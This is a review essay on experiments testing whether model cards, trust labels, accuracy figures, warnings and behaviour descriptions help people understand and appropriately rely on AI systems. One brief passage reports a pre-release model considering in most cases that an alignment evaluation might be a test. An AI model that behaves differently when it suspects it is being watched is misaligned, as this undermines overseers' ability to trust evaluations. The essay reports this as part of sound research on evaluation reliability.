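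They uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 16 models in the later batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the earlier batch rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison models. The average rise across both batches, weighted by the number of models, was about 12%.

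Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. This is unconvincing, because the holiday also fell within the three weeks after the later batch and would have affected the comparison models too. With so few models, chance could account for much of the difference between the batches.

Even a reliable rise in downloads would not show that readers understood the models better. A long, tidy card may make a model look professional to people who never read it. Better understanding could also lower downloads, because a card that clearly describes a serious weakness should lead people whose work it would affect to choose another model.

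### Whether readers find cards understandable

Model cards are difficult for people outside the field. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) showed ten experts in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics a standard card for a program that classifies sentences as positive or negative. All ten doubted that an analyst without training in the field would understand the card or know how to act on it. One called the card's ethics statement a "cop-out" because it conveyed only that there was some bias somewhere.

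The researchers then built an interactive card for the same program. Users could type in a sentence, see how the program classified it, and record whether they agreed. They could also compare the program's accuracy on different groups of sentences, such as those that mention race or gender, and the card warned them when a group was too small to give a reliable figure. One of the experts had shown the need for this warning when they concluded from an earlier design that the program did well on a particular group, then changed their mind after noticing how few sentences were in it.

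Crisan and colleagues interviewed 20 analysts who used such models at work but had no degree-level training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. Of these, 18 found the interactive card easier to read and understand than the standard one, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Four thought it contained too much information.

These answers measure how well people thought they understood the card and whether they wanted to use it. They are probably also biased towards the interactive version, because participants had already studied the standard card and knew the program by the time the researchers demonstrated the new one.

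The interactive card is a promising way to improve users' predictions of the program's output. A user who guesses how the program will classify a sentence before typing it in gets immediate choice feedback. One expert thought that interactive examples would help analysts "build a better mental model" of how the program works and what it lacks. Crisan and colleagues did not ask the analysts to predict the program's output for new sentences, which would have tested this.

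Shortening a card is a simpler way to make it readable. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study in which Bracamonte and colleagues (2023) showed non-experts longer and shorter versions of a model card. Participants rated the longer versions as less understandable, but they rated the AI as slightly less trustworthy after seeing the short version. These ratings measure perceived comprehension and trust, so they do not show which version taught people more. The lower trust might be an improvement if people had trusted the AI too much.

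Bogucka and colleagues came closer to testing comprehension, because their participants had to use what they read. They designed a card that sets out an AI system's purpose, legal risk level, benefits and risks, the data it collects and the accuracy of its models. They recruited 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. The study used two imaginary supermarket systems, one that recognises customers' faces at the checkout and one that reads number plates in the car park. Each participant read a card about one system and a full report about the other, and after each document wrote an email supporting or opposing the system.

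Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. Emails based on the card averaged 3.33, compared with 2.12 for those based on the report. Members of the public scored lower with both documents (2.92 and 1.91), but the card raised their scores by almost as much. They also finished about a minute sooner with the card, and 70% preferred it.

However, the scoring suited the card. An email earned a high mark if it made a clear recommendation and supported it with varied arguments about risks, benefits, data and safeguards. The card covers these topics under separate headings, so a participant could do well by taking a point from each. The study shows that people can find and use information more easily on a card than in a long report. The researchers could not test whether participants could predict how often the checkout would confuse two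 customers, because the checkout did not exist.

### Labels and trust

Labels reduce the information further. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed 16 practitioners about labels modelled on the European Union's energy labels for appliances. The labels rated image classifiers on predictive performance and resource use. Interviewees generally found them easier to understand than research papers and other reports, though some misunderstood parts of them. One valued the label because it helped him "land on a decision immediately". A quick decision is an advantage only if it is a good one, and the interviews measured perceived comprehensibility and trust, not the quality of decisions.

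People respond to a label even when it isn't based on facts about the product. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 German speakers pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Most pictures had a traffic light label, with green for high trustworthiness, yellow for intermediate and red for low. Participants learned that the colours reflected seven criteria from the European Commission, but not what a product had to do to earn each colour. Pfeuffer had paired the colours and products at random.

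When a product had a better colour, participants trusted it more, were more willing to use it, and would pay more for it. The colours affected trust more among people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly.

Pfeuffer concludes that the labels effectively communicated differences in trustworthiness, but the experiment shows that people understand green to be better than red. It measured trust, acceptance, intention to use and price. Participants could not have been right or wrong about the products, because there was nothing to know about them. A real label would also support few specific predictions, because a yellow light could reflect weak privacy protection or frequent errors, which call for different precautions.

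Participants rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow one. Pfeuffer considers this a bias, but an intermediate rating seems reasonable when people have no information. The result suggests that poorly rated products would benefit from having no label, so a voluntary scheme might leave people with too high an opinion of the worst products.

Medical labels contain more detail, but patients may not give the most weight to the details that would help them predict how a device will perform. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) asked 340 US patients about an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In the first of two experiments, participants saw 16 pairs of labels and chose which device they would trust more and which they would rather use.

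Mentioning regulatory approval made participants 19 percentage points more likely to trust a device. High rather than low accuracy added 17 points, and a statement that a healthcare provider checks the results added 16. But whether the developer had validated the device externally or only internally made a difference of less than 3 points. External validation tests the device on patients from outside the group used to build it, so it is some of the best evidence of how well the device will work for new patients.

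In the second experiment, participants rated individual labels. They agreed 84% of the time that a label was easy to understand, but Zhu and colleagues did not test whether they had understood it. The first experiment gives some reason to doubt that they had, since high accuracy raised trust by 22 points among people with high health literacy but by 11 points among those with low health literacy. People with low health literacy may have cared less about accuracy, or may not have known how to interpret the figures. The problem could be larger in the general population, since 78% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree. The two experiments measured trust, willingness to use the device and self-rated comprehension.

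### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

Many chatbots display a short warning such as "AI can make mistakes", which most people already believe. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the US in May 2025. The researchers work for Google and for the Ad Council, which runs public service campaigns. In the survey, 70% of respondents thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never did.

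Respondents also read sample messages and used two colours to highlight words they liked or found helpful and words they disliked or found unhelpful. In one message, "AI can make mistakes" got 1.5 favourable marks for every unfavourable one, while "Verify the results", which followed it, got 4.0.

Kelley and colleagues advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings and to give clear advice on checking. This may be good advice, but the evidence for it is people's preferences, and people may not prefer the warnings that make them more careful. The survey did not show anyone the same warning day after day, or measure whether either phrase changed what people expected of an AI or how often they checked its answers.

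Reminding people to check also does not tell them when to check. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to a question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, and 11% said they checked when the output looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. Relying on suspicion works only if wrong answers look wrong, and participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments were only slightly better than chance at telling an AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

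Some respondents asked for information that a general warning does not provide. One wanted to know how often AI is wrong, and another asked, "What categories are more reliable?"

### Which figure a card should give

A developer answering the first of those questions can choose from many figures, and even a correct one can mislead. The labels in Zhu and colleagues' experiments gave the app's accuracy for people with atrial fibrillation and for people without it. Someone whose watch has just sounded an alert needs a different figure, the share of alerts that are real.

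Suppose the app detects 95% of episodes and correctly stays silent for 95% of people without one, and that 20 of 1,000 wearers have an episode. The app alerts 19 of them, but it also alerts 49 of the other 980, so only 19 of the 68 alerts (28%) are real. A wearer who had read "95% accurate" would expect nearly every alert to be real. Telling wearers that about 3 in 10 alerts are real would be more helpful, as would specifying which wearers this applies to, because the share would be higher among people with known heart problems. Bogucka and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people who struggle with numbers understand risks better as "3 out of 10" than as "30%".

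For a chatbot, separate figures for easy and hard problems would address the mistake that Dreyfuss and Raux found, but an overall figure would not. Developers would have to use categories that users can recognise, since a figure for "out-of-distribution inputs" is useless to someone who cannot tell which inputs those are.

Readers also need to know who measured the figure, and how. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standardised tests. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

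Part of the confusion comes from benchmark names. A claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4% on the mathematics benchmark MATH may refer to MATH-500, a smaller set of problems. Reuel and colleagues therefore link each score to the exact part of the benchmark and the scoring rule behind it. This helps readers judge the evidence for a score, though the researchers did not test whether it helps readers predict how a model will behave.

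Test results are also a weaker guide to ordinary use when a model suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of cases in an alignment evaluation.

An accurate score on a well-documented test may still not show how reliable a model is when people use it repeatedly. Suppose a model answers 97% of the questions correctly on a single try. If it has to answer each question five times, it might get only 86% of them right on all five tries.

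Both figures are correct, but they suit different uses. The single-try figure better fits someone who asks a question once and reads the answer. A company that lets a model process similar forms all day, without anyone checking, needs to know how often the model gets the same kind of form right on every try.

The gap between the figures is also a clue to how predictable the errors are. A model that always failed the same 3% of questions would be right 97% of the time on a single try and consistently right on 97% of the questions. If it instead had an independent 3% chance of error on every attempt, it would get all five attempts at a question right only 86% of the time (0.97⁵), so a drop like this points to scattered errors. A developer could list fixed failures on a card so that users could learn to avoid them. Scattered errors can't be listed in advance, so users would have to check every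 answer that mattered.

Even scattered errors may be more common with some kinds of input than with others. If a developer found that most of them came from misreading images, it could tell users to check whatever the model reads from an image. Users would then know which answers to check, which they can't learn from a figure of 97% or 86%.

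## Randomised tests of stating an AI's accuracy and limits

An accuracy figure or a general warning is easy to write and applies to every user. Randomised experiments show that such statements can change how much people rely on an AI. It is harder to get people to be more careful where the AI is weak but still accept its good advice.

### Stated and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 US crowdworkers to predict whether people at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. In each of 40 cases, participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then switch to it. One group got no accuracy figure. The others read that the model had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of cases in a large data set. The figures were true because the researchers had built four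 models with those accuracies. They picked 40 cases in which all four models made the same predictions, so differences between the groups came from the figure alone.

Participants who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its prediction more often than those who read 60%, 70% or no accuracy figure. Halfway through, a screen showed participants how accurate they and the model had been. For every group, the model had been right in 16 of 20 cases. Stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often participants switched before they saw this screen, and 1.4% afterwards.

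In a second experiment, 757 people read that the model was either 60% or 90% accurate. The higher figure still led to more switching after participants saw the model get all of the first 20 cases right, but had no detectable effect after they saw it get only 11 right. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, compared 50% with 90%. With this wider gap, the stated accuracy had an effect even after participants saw the model get only 11 of 20 right.

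It is unclear whether 20 cases should outweigh a large test. Yin and colleagues had tested their models on 500 people, though participants knew only that the test was large. A model that was right in 300 of those cases and then in 16 of 20 has been right 60.8% of the time overall, so the 20 cases should barely change anyone's estimate of its accuracy. Giving them much more weight makes sense for someone who suspects that the test cases differed from their own, as users of many real products reasonably might.

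The experiments measured switching and self-reported trust, and did not ask participants how accurate they expected the model to be. A simple calculation shows what a figure could have told them. Suppose a person is right with probability $h$ and the model with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the model is

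$$P(\text{model right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h) + h(1-a)}$$

If a person is right 65% of the time, the chance that the model is right when they disagree is 45% if the model's accuracy is 60%, and 83% if it is 90%. Someone who knows only these overall figures should therefore never switch to the weaker model's answer and always switch to the stronger model's. To decide case by case, they would need separate accuracy figures for particular kinds of case.

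Making the overall figure easier to understand does not remove this limitation. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy...*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that familiar analogies helped people understand a system's accuracy but did not necessarily lead them to rely on the system more appropriately or make better decisions.

### Showing people an AI's limits

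A developer can also tell users what makes an AI unreliable. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), tried this with an AI that estimates from a photograph whether a skin lesion is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. In October 2025, they recruited 418 people in the UK, balanced by age, sex and region. Participants learned the signs of skin cancer, the AI's overall accuracy and how to read its output.

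Each participant then assessed 15 of the AI's predictions. Each prediction consisted of a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a reliability score based on how closely the image resembled the AI's training data, and a map of the areas that most influenced the result. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and how trustworthy it was, and estimated its accuracy. The 10% who best estimated the AI's accuracy across their 15 cases could earn a bonus of £1.50.

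The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five introductions and one of five packages of cases. The introduction about the AI's limits showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the AI's output.

| Introduction | Examples shown | Average trust, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Low information | None | 67 |
| Positive | Two confident predictions | 70 |
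| Negative | Two unconfident predictions | 71 |
| Full | One of each | 71 |
| Limits | One of each, plus altered photographs | 73 |

Participants who learned about the AI's limits trusted its predictions about 6 points more than the low-information group did. They also gave higher estimates of its accuracy (75 compared with 69). Both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as participants' general readiness to trust AI. A longer questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole showed no reliable difference after the same adjustment.

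The limits group did not differ detectably from the full group, which saw a confident and an unconfident prediction but no altered photographs. The rise in trust could therefore come from the examples, or simply from the greater amount of information, rather than from learning about the AI's fragility. Still, the study found no sign that the altered photographs made people more cautious.

Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the gap between participants' ratings and the AI's performance. They used six benchmarks for performance, including the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on the 15 cases a participant saw. Only the limits introduction reliably affected calibration in the case-by-case ratings. Compared with the low-information group, it changed the gap on three of the six benchmarks when participants rated trust, and on four when they estimated accuracy.

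Raising everyone's ratings by 6 points brings them closer to a benchmark above them but further from one below, so a change in the gap is not necessarily an improvement. The most natural benchmark is the AI's accuracy on the cases each group saw, and average trust in all five groups was statistically indistinguishable from it, which left little room for improvement on that measure.

On average across the benchmarks, the package of cases explained 31% of the variation in calibration for trust and 33% for estimated accuracy, and the introduction added about 3% to each. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that participants noticed how well the AI was doing, but packages would explain some of the variation even if participants noticed nothing. For example, someone who rates every prediction at 70 is 10 points off for a package where the AI is 60% accurate and 5 points off for one where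 it is 75% accurate. The ratings themselves are better evidence of what participants noticed, and packages explained only 6% to 7% of the variation in ratings.

Participants' judgements did not become detectably better calibrated over the 15 cases. Trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, but this trend was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the introductions. The researchers could not get reliable results from their models of calibration over time, so the study does not test learning precisely.

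The researchers also never told participants the true diagnoses, so participants could not find out when a confident prediction was wrong. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier work, including *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), as evidence that the accuracy people observe often affects their trust more than the accuracy they read about. Their own result does not show what people would learn if they found out the outcomes.

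The main analyses averaged each person's ratings over the 15 cases, so they show whether trust was too high or too low overall but not whether people gave lower ratings to wrong predictions. The study found that the limits introduction raised trust in general. The introduction could have been useful if it had taught people to doubt predictions about blurred or badly lit photographs.

### Telling good AIs from bad ones

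An overall accuracy figure is more useful when it shows that an AI is worse than the person using it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this with transcripts of a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Each of 545 participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. A correct final answer could earn them a $3 bonus.

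The AI's guesses came from GPT-4, but the researchers selected them so that the AI was right in one, two or three of the five transcripts. Half the participants were told how accurate their AI was. This reduced their reliance on the AIs that were right 20% and 40% of the time, but did not affect reliance on the one that was right 60% of the time. People who used the least accurate AI ended up with fewer correct answers than they had given on their own, unless they had been told its accuracy.

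Bhattacharya and colleagues explain the pattern with the rule that people switch if they expect the AI to be more accurate than they are. Learning the AI's true accuracy then changes people's decision only if what they think their own accuracy is lies between the accuracy they expected from the AI and its true accuracy. For example, someone who thinks they are right 40% of the time and expects the AI to be right 60% of the time will stop switching if they learn that it is right 20% of the time, but has no reason to stop if they learn that it is right 50% of the time.

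Participants also estimated how many of the AI's guesses were correct. They relied too much on the weaker AIs because they overestimated them, while the best AI was about as good as they expected. The disclosure therefore worked selectively rather than just lowering trust in all the AIs. However, the disclosed figure was the AI's accuracy on the same five transcripts that participants were judging, which a model card cannot provide because its figures come from past tests.

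In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied a less complete disclosure. (A "lemon" is a product with a hidden defect.) Their 330 participants made 30 decisions about skin cancer, loan applications and fake hotel reviews. Each time, they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AIs, and then learned whether the answer was correct. Good AIs were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The share of bad AIs was 30%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

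Some participants saw only the AIs' names, while others also saw a label giving each AI's accuracy on a test. Every AI with a low figure was bad, but a third of the bad AIs had a high figure.

| Share of bad AIs in the market | Delegations to a bad AI, no label | With accuracy label | Random choice among high-accuracy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
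| 90% | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75.0% |

Erlei and colleagues describe the labelled choices as 15 percentage points worse than optimal in the middle market and 55 points worse in the worst one. This seems too harsh. In the middle market, four good AIs and two bad ones had high-accuracy labels, so someone who used the labels perfectly would still have chosen a bad AI a third of the time. Participants did almost exactly as well as this. In the worst market, they did about 10 points worse than someone using the labels perfectly.

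The labels helped people choose between AIs, but had no detectable effect on how often they used one. Participants with and without labels together delegated about 60% of decisions in the best market, 48% in the middle one and 33% in the worst. In the middle market, an AI chosen at random would be right 45% of the time, and one chosen by its label 65%. Erlei and colleagues expected people deciding alone to be right about 55% of the time, so the average participant there should have delegated with labels but not without them.

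Participants with labels still got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten in the best market and 0.8 more in the middle one, with no reliable gain in the worst. Feedback on each decision did much less to correct people's beliefs about how many AIs were bad. Participants without labels overestimated the number of bad AIs when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their estimates did not improve significantly over time.

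Another 30 people in the worst market saw a second label, for data quality, which let them identify the one good AI with certainty. They still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though that AI was right 90% of the time. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may be overconfident in their own judgement or prefer to stay in control.

### What people expect a chatbot to do

With a chatbot, users also have to guess which tasks it can do at all. An online study from 2024 showed 45 people in the US screenshots of an unnamed chatbot with 26 different prompts typed in, and asked them to rate how likely it was to give correct information or achieve the goal. They gave the highest ratings to factual questions, such as the capital of Portugal, and the lowest to tasks that required access to files on the user's computer or memory of earlier conversations.

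The catalogue records expectations but not errors, because no chatbot answered the prompts. It also goes out of date quickly, since many current assistants can open files and remember past conversations. People who kept the low expectations of 2024 would now underestimate those products.

The researchers tried to adjust expectations by changing the chatbot's appearance. Each participant saw a plain interface, one that resembled a computer terminal, or one with lined paper and handwriting. The researchers predicted that the terminal design would lower expectations for tasks that humans do better than computers, and that the handwritten design would lower them for tasks that computers do better. The designs made no significant difference for most prompts or for any of the general skills. Participants did expect better common-sense reasoning from the terminal design than from the handwritten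 one, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. With so many ratings and only about 15 people per design, a few differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

This was a weak test of disclosure because none of the designs told participants what the chatbot could do, and participants did not find the terminal significantly more technical than the other designs. The study shows that appearance alone is a poor way to correct expectations, and its authors recommend trying explicit information instead.

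Stating an AI's limits should easily correct some expectations. O'Brien, Santos Alves and Baltes (2025) studied how people use chatbots for programming, using conversations from the WildChat collection, and found signs that users wrongly expected features such as web access, the ability to run code, and output other than text. A product either has such a feature or lacks it, so a short statement could correct the mistake. It would be much harder to state in advance how often the same product will find the bug in a user's program.

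Even a true statement of what a chatbot is for can raise expectations too high. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave 199 computer science students a tutor based on GPT-4 to help with an assignment. Before using it, some students read the tutor's full instructions, some read a summary of its goals and restrictions, and the rest read an unrelated text. On a 7-point scale, expected helpfulness rose by 0.36 among those who read about the tutor and by 0.03 among the rest. After use, ratings fell by 1.28 among those who had read about the tutor and by 0.83 among the rest. The summary said the tutor would provide hints and good learning strategies, but this was only what it was intended to do.

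The tutor often gave poor help with the first question. Students answered it alone, then revised their answers with the tutor's help, and their scores fell by an average of 0.10 marks out of 1. Yet their confidence rose by 0.94 points on a 7-point scale. Students who had read the full instructions gained less confidence than those who had read the unrelated text, but they did not perform significantly better.

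For half the students, the tutor also ended its replies with a reminder to check the answer. Of these students, 42% left their first answer unchanged, compared with 36% of those who saw no reminder. Bo and colleagues conclude that reminders may reduce overreliance. But the tutor tended to mislead students on the question used, so any drop in reliance would look like an improvement. The experiment had no question on which the tutor gave good advice, so it could not show whether students had become more selective.

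### Warnings of political bias

A warning can also change how people respond to an AI when its advice is sound. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 people in the US discuss an economic belief with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1). Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. They instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

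Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, and are not "definitive sources of truth". The remaining half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, left for Republicans and right for Democrats. For half of them, the warning also described political donations or statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and showed him with a politician from the opposing party.

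Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the longer one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. Without a warning, 34.4% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% after the longer partisan warning.

The general warning had no detectable effect. It reduced persuasion by an estimated 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 0.20-point reduction to a 0.15-point increase. A moderate effect is still possible, but the result fits the suspicion that people pay little attention to vague statements that an AI may be wrong.

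After reading the partisan warnings, both Republicans and Democrats were more likely to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. But they did not apply this expectation selectively. If a Republican who supports rent control reads that ChatGPT leans left, the warning gives them no reason to discount ChatGPT's argument against rent control, because that argument goes against the supposed bias. Yet the warnings still reduced persuasion when DiGiuseppe and Robison took into account whether the mistaken belief matched the person's party line.

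In their conversations, people who read the longer partisan warning wrote more and argued more, so they had not simply stopped listening. This left them further from the economists' consensus, though it would have been welcome if it had helped them find errors.

The longer warning also reduced trust in AI chatbots in general to provide reliable information, by about 0.10 standard deviations. Some of this wider effect was reasonable, because the text began with large language models in general, not only ChatGPT. But the warning was only about political, economic and social issues, while the trust question covered any topic the person cared about.

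## Experiments that describe in words where an AI fails

A behaviour description can give users a reason to doubt some answers and accept others, which an overall accuracy figure cannot. Users benefit only if they recognise the cases it covers and have a better option than taking the AI's answer. Some researchers show the description beside each case it applies to. Others teach descriptions in advance and leave users to work out where they apply, which is harder.

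### Descriptions displayed beside each case

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) propose behaviour descriptions as a stopgap for known faults, since retraining a model to remove one weakness can create others. They recommend short descriptions that cover only common or serious failures and are specific enough to act on.

To test the idea, the researchers randomly assigned 225 US crowdworkers to one of three tasks: telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, sorting satellite images into ten types of scene, or identifying ten species of bird. In each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the AI's answers along with behaviour descriptions. The researchers excluded 16 people from the analysis, most of whom had failed an attention check.

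The researchers simulated the AI's answers to control its errors. Each participant judged 30 items, and ten of these were of kinds that the AI handled badly.

| Items | AI's accuracy | Hotel reviews | Satellite images | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | Any | Any | Any |
| 5 | 40% | Under 50 words | Clouds and glaciers | Cactus wrens and house wrens |
| 5 | 20% | More than three exclamation marks | Meadows and golf courses | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

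People in the description group read a sentence beside each of these ten items, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" or a warning that the AI often confused two classes.

People given descriptions were more accurate than people working alone at judging reviews (by 6 to 22 percentage points, with 95% confidence) and at identifying birds (by 0 to 16 points). The difference was not significant for satellite images. People working alone already classified about 90% of those correctly, so a weaker AI could do little to improve their accuracy. Identifying birds was the only task in which people given descriptions outperformed both the AI and people working alone.

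These comparisons mix the effect of the descriptions with the effect of having an AI at all. People with descriptions did not have significantly higher overall accuracy on any task than people who saw only the AI's answers.

Cabrera and colleagues think descriptions can help in two ways. First, people can override the AI where they know it fails. This clearly happened with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on them than people with no AI, and descriptions prevented this. For the other five kinds of item that the AI handled poorly, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

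Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override the AI on the fake reviews. A description that told them to choose the opposite answer might have worked better. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right about only 20% of a certain kind, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone with no skill at spotting fakes could have got 26 of 30 right by reversing the AI's answer on every review with a warning and accepting it on the rest. Always accepting it would have given 22.

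The second way descriptions can help is by leading people to rely more on the AI where no warning appears. In all three tasks, people with descriptions did somewhat better on the 20 ordinary items than people who saw only the AI's answers. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that an AI seems more dependable when its errors are confined to known kinds of case. They call this the more consistent of the two effects, but on ordinary items they report significant differences only in comparisons with people who had no AI. Descriptions also did not significantly change ratings of trust or helpfulness, or people's willingness to use the AI again.

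The design probably favoured the descriptions. Everyone who worked with the AI read that it was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 22 of the 30 items, or 73%. Cabrera and colleagues argue that this could not distort the comparison because both groups read the same figure. However, the descriptions partly corrected that figure, while people who saw only the AI's answers had nothing to correct it. Telling them the true figure might have made them more cautious and narrowed the gap between the groups.

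The weak cases were also unusually common. An AI that is right on 95% of ordinary cases and 30% of weak ones is 90% accurate overall only if about 1 case in 13 is weak. In the experiment, 1 case in 3 was weak, so descriptions had more chances to help than they would in everyday use.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, avoided some of these problems by using a real model, which predicted whether Californians earned more than $80,000 and was right 80% of the time. They trained a second, simpler model on its mistakes to sort the Californians into groups, then calculated how often the AI was right about each group. Some of their 272 participants saw this figure beside every prediction as the "AI's accuracy for similar individuals". Others saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, only its overall accuracy, or no information about its performance. A further group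 worked without an AI.

Participants were more accurate when given any information about the AI's performance than when given none. The confidence score and the figure for similar individuals both helped people tell when to trust a prediction, though the latter seemed only slightly better. The figure for similar individuals could help only to a limited extent because the researchers chose the items so that it was misleadingly high for half of the AI's errors.

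In both experiments, the information appeared on screen with the case it concerned. Participants never had to remember a description or decide whether it applied, so the results do not show whether they could have predicted the AI's failures without the information in front of them.

### Teaching descriptions in advance

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that finds where people rely on an AI wrongly, describes those cases in words and teaches people the descriptions before they start work. In an earlier experiment, participants had to describe an AI's weak areas themselves, and only half did so accurately.

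The system starts with records of how people answer alone and when they choose to use the AI. It converts each image or question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar items close together. It then searches for regions, which are clusters of similar items where people would do better if they changed their habit and either used the AI or ignored it. The gain from teaching a rule for region $N$ is

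$$G(N) = \sum_{i \in N} \left[\ell_i(\text{habit}) - \ell_i(\text{rule})\right]$$

where $\ell_i$ is 1 if a person following the habit or the rule gets item $i$ wrong, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a region contains 60 images on which people usually accept the AI's answer and end up with 25 errors. If they would make only 10 errors by ignoring the AI, the rule "ignore the AI here" has a gain of 15. The system adds one region at a time. Each must have at least a minimum gain and be neither too small nor too large, and the same advice must suit a set share of its items.

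This differs from searching for the AI's errors. If the AI often fails on a kind of question but people do no better alone, telling them to ignore the AI doesn't help.

Next, a language model receives captions for 15 items inside the region and 5 outside it, and writes a description of the region that separates the two groups. The system then looks for the outside item that best fits the description and the inside item that fits it worst. The language model uses these counterexamples to revise the description.

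For example, one region contained night-time pictures of highways without cars. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather but not the missing cars, because captions mention cars only when they are present. The system found a picture of a city street at night with many cars, and after two revisions the description specified an "uncongested highway".

Before the lessons, users do some practice examples and read a human-AI card, which is like a model card but also includes people's accuracy. For an AI that detects traffic lights in blurred photographs, the card listed average accuracies of 78% for the AI and 72% for people. It also listed the AI's accuracy on images with no traffic lights (86%) and on images with one to four (62%). Users could not easily apply these two figures because their task was to decide whether an image contained a traffic light. Separate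 accuracies for when the AI reports a light and when it reports none would have been more practical.

Each lesson then covers one region. The user answers an example, for which they can use the AI's answer, and learns whether they and the AI were right. Next they see a description of the region, advice on whether to use the AI there, how accurate people and the AI are, and more examples. MIT News gives "ignore AI when it is a highway during the night" as a possible rule. At the end, users repeat the lessons they got wrong.

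Mozannar and colleagues tested the system with about 50 people per condition on the traffic light task and on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. For MMLU, participants saw an answer and a one-sentence explanation from GPT-3.5. The questions came from 14 subjects: five where GPT-3.5 did much better than its average, five where it did much worse, and four in between. In some conditions, the system's advice also appeared on screen during the test.

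| Condition | Traffic lights | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, after lessons, with on-screen advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| People with AI, with on-screen advice only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, after practice without descriptions | 80.4% | Not tested |

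On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points over using the AI without them (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). People also chose the AI's answer more often, 25.5% of the time instead of 16.5%, and took about two seconds less per image.

It is less clear that the descriptions produced this gain. People in the last condition read no descriptions, but practised with feedback on examples chosen by a different method. They scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than the group without lessons. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that practice alone does not explain the gain. But the relevant comparison is between 82.6% and 80.4%, a difference with a standard error of about 1.9 points, so chance could easily account for it.

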